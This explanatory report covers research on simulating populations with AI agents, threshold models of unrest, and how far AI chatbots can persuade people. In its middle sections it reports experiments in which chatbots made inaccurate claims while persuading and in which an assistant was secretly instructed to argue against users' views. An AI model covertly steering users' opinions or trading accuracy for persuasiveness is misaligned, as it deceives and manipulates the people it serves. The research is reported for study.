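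The models may still have learned something. Chance could produce an RMSE of up to 3.5 points in Sweden, even with nearly 5,000 people in the test group. An experiment of this size can show that a forecast of 45 points is wrong, but it can't distinguish a good forecast from a mediocre one when the real effects are only a few points. The open models were also fairly small, and larger ones might do better. Kolluri and colleagues did improve predictions for new experiments by training on SocSci210, but they measured how closely the model matched people's answers. Batistoni and colleagues found that a model can match outcomes without learning what changes them.

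### People who decide together

In most of these experiments, each participant responds alone. But people often discuss the messages they hear, and committees or leaders with advisers make some decisions. Zhu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could predict how such groups respond, using three foreign policy experiments from 2022. The experiments varied whether a choice involved gains or losses, how many people died in a military incident whose cause was unclear, and whether a proposal came from an adversary.

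Some participants decided alone, some discussed the problem as equals, and others advised a leader who made the final choice. The simulation, which assigned the same roles, reproduced the human findings in all three individual experiments. Its effects were in the same direction as the human ones in five of the six group comparisons. Coin tosses would match at least five of the six about one time in nine, so the group result is encouraging but weak evidence.

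The task was also fairly easy in some respects. The experiments concerned well-known biases, such as people's greater willingness to take risks when they face a loss, and GPT-4o's training data probably included discussions of them. Discussion did little to reduce the biases in the human experiments, so a model that ignored it and repeated its individual predictions could have scored well. The simulation predicted the size of effects less reliably, and Zhu and colleagues recommend using it to choose which treatments to test on human groups.

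Simulated discussions may also differ from real ones in ways that comparing final decisions would miss. In another study that Zhu and colleagues cite, human and simulated groups worked on the same reasoning task, and the simulated groups reached agreement sooner.

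## Can simulated societies predict unrest and sudden shifts of opinion?

Whether a person joins a protest, a strike or a run on a bank depends on how many others already have, so a society's behaviour can shift suddenly even when hardly anyone's preferences have changed.

### One threshold in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains such shifts by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person will. The paper's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

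If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

| Thresholds in a crowd of 100 | Average threshold | Final number of rioters |
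|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everybody | 1.00 | 0 |

The third crowd comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Its members are by far the most willing to act, but nothing happens because nobody will go first.

The general rule is short. If *r(t)* is the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and *F(x)* is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

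*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

and the process stops when the share who have joined equals the share who are willing to join at that level.

The effect of a message therefore depends on who receives it. A leaflet that lowered one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would turn the second crowd into the first and add 99 rioters. Lowering someone's threshold from 60 to 59 instead would add none. The average change in thresholds is the same in both cases, so an experiment that measured only this average would give the same result for both.

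Better polling offers only limited help. A pollster who interviewed half of the 100 people at random would have an even chance of missing the one person who matters. The problem persists in large populations. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent of the group. As the standard deviation increases towards 12.2, the final share of rioters rises gradually to about 6 per cent, then jumps to nearly 100. With a standard deviation of 12.0, the riot would stop at about 4 per cent of the population, while at 12.4 almost everyone would join. Even if people knew their own thresholds and reported them honestly, a poll of 1,000 would put either of these populations on the wrong side of the jump nearly a quarter of the time.

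The same city can also behave differently from one evening to the next. Suppose its residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14 per cent will contain exactly one person willing to start but nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent. So, by chance, about half of all crowds will produce at most one rioter, even if the city's mood doesn't change.

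Macy and Evtushenko object that real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. In their model, people sometimes act too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent. At Granovetter's critical spread, only a quarter of crowds of 100 reached nearly full participation when everyone followed their threshold exactly. With the errors, all of them did, because somebody eventually acted before their threshold was met and participation kept spreading. The errors made crowds of 1,000 predictable even faster, but made little difference to groups of ten.

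This weakens the idea that a whole nation's behaviour could depend on one person's threshold. However, the same errors can start a cascade in a population that would otherwise have stayed quiet for lack of instigators. Macy and Evtushenko found that outcomes in such populations became harder to predict. They suggest this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

### Societies of language models

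A threshold model reduces each person to one number, which the researcher has to supply. Language-model agents can argue, remember and choose whom to talk to, so their thresholds could in principle emerge from their conversations. Several teams have built simulated societies of such agents.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a game played by 24 agents. In each round, two of them each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. The whole population still settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds per agent, and so did groups of 200.

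Some letters won far more often than others, even when agents with no memory showed no preference between them. The preference appeared only after the agents had interacted, so testing them one at a time could not have revealed it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can also magnify or overturn individual models' preferences, and that these effects do not grow steadily with group size. A trial with 50 agents may therefore be a poor guide to what 5,000 would do.

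Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority, agents that always used a rival letter, and measured how large it had to be to convert everyone else. In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent. Among the language models it ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter, and one population abandoned its weaker letter without any committed minority. Estimates for people also vary, and Ashery and colleagues cite figures from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership. They say they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people.

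In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 agents, run on GPT-3.5, political opinions on a five-point scale from left to right, with 40 per cent starting as neutral. The agents wrote reasons for their views, tried to persuade one another, decided whether to keep in touch and updated their opinions. The neutral share fell to 0.4 per cent on gun control and 5.1 per cent on abortion. Agents increasingly talked to those who agreed with them, and two camps formed.

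At first the left-wing camp was much larger than the right-wing one, unlike in the United States. The researchers traced this to agents contradicting their own stated opinions, which right-wing agents did more often. They had the agents check themselves for consistency, after which the camps were about equal in size. The researchers had a good reason for this correction, but they made it after seeing the mismatch, so in Ventura and Rodrigues's terms the balance between the camps is closer to calibration than to prediction.

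The same simulation tested ways of reducing polarisation. The most effective was instructing agents to be open to other views, which reduced it by 11.8 per cent. That result is weak evidence about people, because a real population won't simply follow such an instruction.

Larger simulations have found other familiar patterns. He, Wallis and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, studied 33,299 chatbots on a simulated social network. Bots formed communities with others that used the same language, and those that mostly used English also grouped around similar content. Clustering by language is a fairly easy test, since it requires little more than bots replying to posts in their own language. The lead author works for the company Artificial Societies. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*,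 also found that language-model agents formed ties with similar agents and influenced one another, but that their toxic posts followed different patterns from humans'.

The most ambitious simulators reproduce whole platforms or cities. In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a copy of a social media site, with profiles, followers, daily activity patterns and an algorithm that chooses which posts each agent sees. They loaded it with data on the users in 198 real Twitter cascades, in each of which 100 to 700 people had spread a post, and compared the simulated spread with the real one. The average error was about 30 per cent. The simulation matched the number of people reached fairly well, but its chains of reposts were too short. This tests the simulator against real human behaviour, but only on cascades that had already happened, and a 30 per cent error is hard to judge without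 a simple statistical forecast for comparison.

In a second comparison, which used Reddit, agents and people responded similarly to comments that started with one like. When a comment started with one dislike, agents tended to add more dislikes, whereas people tended to push the score back up. A simulation with this bias could show a complaint growing into widespread outrage that real people would have prevented.

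Yang and colleagues also ran OASIS with a million agents, which took up to a week on 24 specialised processors. They released four true news stories and four false ones, and the false ones led to more posts on every topic. They could not compare this result with a real outcome because they had invented the false stories.

*AgentSociety*, by Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), simulates more than 10,000 agents who have jobs, emotions and needs and move around a city. The paper reports that the simulation reproduced known findings on five subjects, including polarisation, universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane. The researchers built the agents from established theories in psychology and economics, so some of the realism came from the design.

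### Comparisons with human groups

All these simulations produced recognisable patterns, but recognising a pattern afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Polarisation and clustering are among the best-known features of social media. A forecaster needs to know whether a particular population will split, when, and over what.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 fairly small open models with published results from human groups. In one game, four players decide each round how much of their money to put into a common pool. People typically start by giving about half, and their contributions fall to about 15 per cent by the tenth round as they react to others who give less. Eight of the 11 models with enough data started close to the human level, but none ended close to it, and seven gave more at the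 end than at the start. When players followed a simple rule of giving more when others did, contributions fell from 48 per cent to 7 per cent, much as they do among people.

A simulation can pass a survey-style test at the start and still go wrong once its members begin to react to one another. This is a serious problem for forecasting unrest, because that is when a cascade would begin. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) points to the opposite danger, that a simulated group can look right as a whole while its members do not behave like the people they represent.

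Small changes to the set-up also affected the results. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two choices in the opposite order, one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. In simulations, a committed minority had to make up anywhere from 20 per cent to more than 40 per cent of the group to overturn a convention, compared with 21 to 25 per cent among people. Two teams simulating the same town with different models could therefore disagree about whether a group of activists would succeed.

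The agents also agreed too easily. Even when each saw the list of names in a different order, they settled on a shared name two to 28 times as fast as in the standard mathematical model of the game. A simulated society made of copies of one AI model reaches consensus more easily, and might shift together when a real population would not.

Bin Tareaf tested whether the models were repeating famous results from memory by changing the rewards in a game where one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other can refuse. Refusing normally earns nothing, but in the new version it earned 40 points, so a player who wanted the most points would refuse any offer below 40. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason did this consistently. Another began refusing offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned more. This is close to how people play the original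 game. The frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable and may respond better to changed rewards, but they are also better able to recognise a famous experiment.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) supports this last worry. It reviewed 576 simulation studies and gave their instructions to six recent models, which correctly identified the purpose of the simulation in 65 per cent of cases. About half of the prompts settled the outcome in advance by constraining the agents, for example by telling them to show confirmation bias. Only 36 per cent of the studies that could be assessed used real human data as their reference, and many of the others compared their results with theoretical models. When five representative experiments were repeated under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

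### Forecasts from past events

Governments and researchers also forecast unrest more conventionally, by looking for patterns in news and records of past events. EMBERS, a system developed for a US intelligence research programme, began issuing alerts about protests in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. It used tweets, news, blogs and economic data, and an independent team scored its alerts against what happened. EMBERS did better than forecasts based only on how often protests had occurred before, and it anticipated the rise and fall of protests in Brazil in June 2013. One of its methods was to look for announcements of planned protests, which are easier to forecast than spontaneous ones.

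ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Such forecasts tend to be most accurate where fighting is already under way, because recent violence is a good guide to next month's. Outbreaks in peaceful countries are much harder to forecast, partly because they are so rare. If conflict broke out in two of 100 peaceful countries each year, a system that predicted both outbreaks and wrongly flagged a tenth of the other countries would raise about 12 alarms, about ten of them false.

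Language models could improve such systems by turning news in many languages into records of events, or by estimating the risks directly. How much they add is still uncertain but easy to measure. A developer could publish a model's forecasts every month alongside those of ViEWS and score both once the outcomes are known. Developers could test simulated societies the same way, which would be far more informative than showing again that a simulation can reproduce a familiar pattern.

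### What more data would not settle

A person may not know her own threshold, because it describes what she would do in a situation that has not happened yet. If dissent is dangerous, she also has a reason to hide it. Macy and Evtushenko note that researchers have used such concealment to explain why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse came as surprises. A language model trained on what people say in public will reproduce the false impression that this concealment creates.

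Even if a forecaster knew everyone's threshold, the outcome could still depend on who happens to be in the square and whom they know there. Granovetter found that when people gave more weight to their friends' behaviour than to strangers', the most common result was a single rioter in a crowd where everybody had previously rioted. In the simulation of polarisation by Piao, Lu and colleagues, replacing the agents' own network with a random or fixed one produced one dominant camp instead of two. A forecaster can still give probabilities, such as the roughly even chance that a crowd in Granovetter's city will stay quiet. That would help the city decide how many police officers to have on call, but not predict which evening it will need them.

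People may also react to the forecast itself. A government that expects a protest can make concessions or arrest the organisers, and the protest may then never happen, which makes a good forecast look like a false alarm. A forecast can also bring about what it predicts, because people decide whether to join partly by guessing how many others will. (Artificial accounts that feign a crowd could exploit the same tendency.)

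In Granovetter's second crowd, where one person's threshold rose from 1 to 2, a forecast of either one rioter or 100 would come true if everyone believed it. If people expect one rioter, only the person with a threshold of 0 will act, but if they expect 100, everyone's threshold is met. A forecaster could not tell which forecast was right by collecting more data about the crowd, because the outcome would depend on which one people believed.

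## How far can messages move a whole population?

A model that picks the most persuasive of 100 leaflets can move a population no further than that leaflet can. In American general elections, even professional campaigns change very few votes.

### Campaigns before chatbots

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a real campaign wrote to, called or visited a random selection of the voters it wanted to persuade, and researchers measured the effect on how they voted or planned to vote. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The margin of error included zero and extended up to about one voter in 175.

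In Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, canvassers from the organisation Working America spoke to people on their doorsteps, and the average effect was still zero, so the letters probably didn't fail just because most voters threw them away.

Timing and party labels affect how far messages move voters. Messages that arrived more than two months before a general election moved people by about 2 points when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. In one study, television advertising gained 5.4 points at first, but a later survey found no gain. In votes on ballot measures, where the options carry no party labels, the average effect was 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and by the autumn have heard the arguments they care to remember. A vote on the town's wind farm would be more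 like a ballot measure, so a leaflet could plausibly move its readers by 2 points.

An average effect near zero could hide large effects that cancel out. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested for this in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* by repeating one experiment over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, a representative sample of Americans watched either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. Across 49 campaign advertisements and 34,000 people, the average effect on how favourably people saw the candidate was 0.05 on a five-point scale. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside the battleground states, so there was little difference between groups for a model to predict.

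These participants watched because they were asked to in a survey. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested advertisements in the field, where the ads received more than 1.1 million impressions, and compared official election results across precincts, the small areas in which Americans vote. The effect on the Democratic vote share was again small.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in all. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more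 persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at every turn, much like the leaflet-ranking task. Choosing replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and made a small one about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group without much computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

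The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which was 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to a person's moral values was less persuasive than the simple instruction. Asking for facts and evidence also reduced accuracy. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

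Skilled people do less well than AI at persuading others in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), both argued for the same British policies to people who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
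| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion-level debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

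The same project tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence, more than three times as much. However, the canvassers communicated in text, not face to face.

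Changing minds and prompting action seem to be different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models encouraged people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and supplying facts was the least effective of eight strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

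Most of the roughly 100-fold gap between these figures and Kalla and Broockman's 0.13 points has nothing to do with AI. The chatbots argued about policies, on which many people have no firm view, while the campaigns tried to change votes for candidates with party labels. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with videos on the same policies. A three-minute video of a teacher and a conversation with a chatbot each raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 points. In a second experiment, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as a chatbot. These chatbots used older models than those that beat the debaters, so newer ones may be more persuasive than video.

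### When nobody has to listen

All these experiments paid people for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

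The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. The covert argument did have a small detectable effect on a scale combining three questions, about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, and by the end 60 per cent had seen basic income mentioned. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the chatbot's assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so low exposure accounts for about a twofold difference in effect. Among the people it reached, the covert argument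 still had only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. This may be partly because the chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, participants were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train the model to persuade, and its users would not have agreed to take part in a study.

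Political conversations with chatbots are also uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that political questions made up 5 to 18 per cent of queries in two other collections of chatbot conversations, but that only 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The share may be low partly because people have only recently begun using chatbots this way.

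### Does tailoring a message help?

If people respond differently to the same argument, a campaign might do better by sending each group a different one. Suppose half of the town's voters are tenants and half are homeowners, and the wind farm's supporters have two leaflets.

| Leaflet | Effect on tenants | Effect on homeowners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bills | 3 points | 1 point | 2 points |
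| Cleaner air | 1 point | 2 points | 1.5 points |
| *The better leaflet for each group* | *3 points* | *2 points* | *2.5 points* |

Tailoring adds half a point to what the campaign would gain by sending everyone the leaflet about bills. It helps only if different groups have different best messages. If the leaflet about bills moved homeowners by 2 points and the one about clean air moved them by 1, tailoring would add nothing. Tenants would still respond more strongly than homeowners, but the leaflet about bills would be best for both.

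The campaign also has to know which group each voter belongs to. In the table, the wrong leaflet moves either group by only 1 point, so if a third of voters received the wrong one, the average would fall back to 2 points, erasing the advantage. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found a similar risk in real appeals, where donation requests did worst when they were personalised for the wrong kind of person. Correctly personalised requests beat generic ones in only one of its two studies.

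Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Velez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and others in which targeting made a clear difference for messages about an immigration policy, while messages about basic income worked whether or not researchers had selected them carefully. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages with and without information about each reader. On average, the tailored messages were no more persuasive than the best general message. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that this did not prove that tailoring fails, and that it might give an advantage with better models.

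Tests of AI conversations have since found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear gain from tailoring. The strongest evidence comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) with 76,977 people. The researchers gave models each person's opinions and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the typical effect, and no method added more than 1 point. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still calls the evidence mixed in its review of the field, because GPT-4 outperformed human debaters in one study when it knew its opponent's demographic details.

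Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) report a more favourable result in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They matched political advertisements to people's personalities, and estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw the advertisements. However, they measured how persuasive people found an advertisement, and Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely correspond to how much a message changes people's minds.

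Whom a campaign contacts can matter more than what it tells them. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those groups. In one state, Kalla and Broockman report, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. This approach did not work everywhere, and it required large experiments on real voters. A simulated population could replace those experiments at lower cost if it could find the same groups, but predicting how effects differ between groups is among the tasks models have done worst.

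### From readers to a population

The effect of a message on a whole population depends on three quantities:

*shift in the population = share reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts*

Suppose a message reaches 30 per cent of voters and moves support among them by 2 points, and a third of that effect lasts until the vote. Support among all voters then shifts by 0.3 × 2 × ⅓ = 0.2 points. In the town of 1,000, 300 people read the leaflet, six change sides and two of them vote for their new side.

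The next table applies the same formula to measured effects. The 30 per cent reach is an assumption, but the last row uses a measured rate.

| Type of contact | Share reached | Effect at first | Share that lasts | Shift in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 2 points | 33% | 0.2 points |
| Contact late in a general election | 30% | 0.13 points | 100% | 0.04 points |
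| Contact before a ballot measure | 30% | 3.2 points | 100% | 1 point |
| AI conversation, about ten months later | 30% | 12.9 points | 15% | 0.6 points |
| AI conversation that people have to choose | 0.9% | 13 points | 38% | 0.04 points |

The figures for AI conversations come from policy questions, so the effects on votes between parties would probably be smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a contest between AI and human persuaders and questioned the same participants again ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

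The last row shows how much the number of votes gained depends on reach. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If 5 points of the effect lasted, as they did after five weeks in the survey experiment, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

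Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertisements, but this comparison heavily favours the chatbots. They assumed that a chatbot would be as effective in real life as in a survey, while an advertisement would keep only 1 per cent of its effect, the lowest estimate they collected from 12 experts. With the experts' median estimate of 14 per cent, advertisements would be far cheaper than chatbots, at about $7 per vote.

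### Small effects in close contests

A shift of 0.2 points would not have changed the result of most elections, but it would have changed some. Moving 0.2 points from one candidate to the other changes the margin between them by 0.4 points. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. A shift of that size would have reversed the result in Michigan but not in the other two states, and Hillary Clinton needed all three to win the presidency.

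Researchers who find small effects often add that these effects could still decide a close election. Coppock did so in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Yale's account of the advertising study, and so do Velez and colleagues. If the margin in a competitive race is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 points either way, changing it by 0.4 points will alter the winner in 2 per cent of such races. Someone who wants to win one particular election gains very little from that. But a party or foreign government that could do the same in 100 competitive races would expect to change the winner in two of them, which might be enough to decide who controls a closely divided legislature.

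The formula assumes that nobody argues the other side. If both sides can buy equally persuasive AI, much of their influence may cancel out. The advantage is larger for anyone whose opponents can't respond, such as a company that decides which positions its chatbot will argue for. The formula also leaves out people who already agree. The petition experiments suggest that AI may be better at getting supporters to act than at converting opponents, and a campaign can win by raising its own side's turnout without changing anyone's opinion.

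Small effects could also accumulate if they last. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, almost nothing would have remained after ten months, yet in the later contest about 15 per cent did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that part of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts.

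The effect of repeated conversations depends on whether each one adds to the lasting change or only renews it. If each of 12 monthly conversations added a lasting 1.9 points, together they could move a person's agreement by more than 20 points in a year, whereas if they only renewed the same change, the result would be about the same as after a single conversation. The covert experiment offers some evidence against accumulation. Its effect did not clearly grow from week to week, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded. But those arguments were only passing remarks, so settling the question would take an experiment with full conversations, repeated over months and followed up a year later.

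Ordinary experiments are too small to detect a campaign that shifts a population by 0.2 points. With opinion split 60 to 40, a researcher would need nearly a million people in each group to detect that shift reliably. Kalla and Broockman's average for late contact, which pools many experiments, is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.55, so their "zero" doesn't rule out effects that could decide a close race. A campaign or platform can run a larger experiment by randomly assigning whole districts and comparing official results, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with precincts. This would also include effects on people who never saw the message but heard about it from a neighbour. It could still miss a rare cascade like the one in Granovetter's crowd, because the cascade might happen in only one or two districts.

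## Who has used population models to influence the public?

Political consultants were selling simulated electorates more than sixty years before language models could produce them. Companies and governments have since often claimed to know what would move a public, but they have hardly ever run experiments that could test those claims. Most of the record comes from sales material, leaked documents and investigations by outsiders.

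### The People Machine

In 1959 Ed Greenfield, an American political consultant, founded the Simulmatics Corporation to help the Democrats win back the White House. His researchers, led by Ithiel de Sola Pool of MIT, collected old surveys of more than 100,000 voters, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018), and sorted the voters into 480 types. Digital Trends gives "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female" as an example. They also sorted the survey questions into 52 issue clusters. To estimate a state's vote, they multiplied each type's support for a candidate by the number of such voters there and added up the results, an early form of post-stratification.

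Greenfield and Pool said their model would predict the effect of a campaign speech as well as estimate the vote. In *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, the historian Jill Lepore quotes their example of a candidate considering a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South. They said the model would predict the speech's effect on each of 1,000 groups of voters. It might show that the candidate would lose 2 to 3 per cent of the vote in Southern states that the Democrats would win anyway, but gain half a per cent in a crucial Northern state.

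Their data could not support such a forecast. Dividing 100,000 interviews among 480 types leaves about 200 for each, and even a random sample of 200 people has a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. Some of that error cancels out when the types are combined. But the surveys recorded what people thought, not how they would respond to a speech, so the researchers had to supply the responses themselves. For example, to simulate the effect of John F. Kennedy's Catholicism on the 1960 election, they assumed that Protestant Democrats with anti-Catholic views would desert him and that some Catholic Republicans would switch to him.

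Simulmatics told John F. Kennedy's campaign that he had already lost most of the votes he would lose over his religion, and that open bigotry would now win him sympathy. It advised him to confront the prejudice directly and take a firm stand on civil rights. Kennedy did both and won very narrowly. *Before Google and Facebook* (Mnookin, 2020) describes a *Harper's* article, published weeks later, that credited the victory to a secret computer called the "People Machine". The company encouraged this story. But Lepore, interviewed on KETR (2020), said no one can establish whether Kennedy would have done the same without the advice.

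Pool and his colleague Robert Abelson reported in 1961 that the simulation's estimates for 32 Northern states had a correlation of 0.82 with Kennedy's actual share of the vote, even though the surveys it used were at least two years old. That was a good result for the time. It showed that the model could predict where Kennedy would be strong, but did not show whether it could predict what would increase his support.

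Many Americans thought Simulmatics' machine sinister when they learned of it, and the Computer History Museum's *The People Machine* describes near-universal condemnation. Clients were less impressed by the machine, and in 1964 the writer Irving Kristol called Simulmatics "a struggling little company" (quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily). The company later tried to predict riots and study opinion in wartime Vietnam, and went bankrupt in 1970.

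Orrin Clotworthy, whom the CIA identifies as one of its officers at the time, had similar but more cautious hopes in 1962. Clotworthy's *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers* proposed predicting elections from figures such as refrigerator sales, the birth rate and attendance at bullfights, without asking voters anything. This would help in police states, where pollsters could not get honest answers. Clotworthy compared people to gas molecules, whose individual movements are erratic but cancel out in large numbers. The comparison works when errors are independent, but not when people copy one another, like the crowd in Granovetter's square.

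Clotworthy also imagined that President Tito of Yugoslavia became less popular whenever his people drank more plum brandy. The CIA could then track his popularity by secretly collecting figures on drinking, until Tito found out and had the figures falsified. The correlation would help the CIA measure opinion, but it would not show that sending free brandy could bring Tito down. Clotworthy thought that computers were already fast enough for this work, but that researchers still lacked knowledge of cause and effect, which he expected to take years to acquire.

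### Cambridge Analytica

Simulmatics modelled types of voter, whereas Cambridge Analytica, a British company that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential campaign, claimed to model individual voters. It obtained its best-known data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic whose Facebook app offered a personality quiz. Around 300,000 people took the quiz, and the app also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million people. Because quiz results could be linked to Facebook "likes", the company could estimate the personality traits of people who had never taken the quiz and, in theory, send each of them a suitable advertisement.

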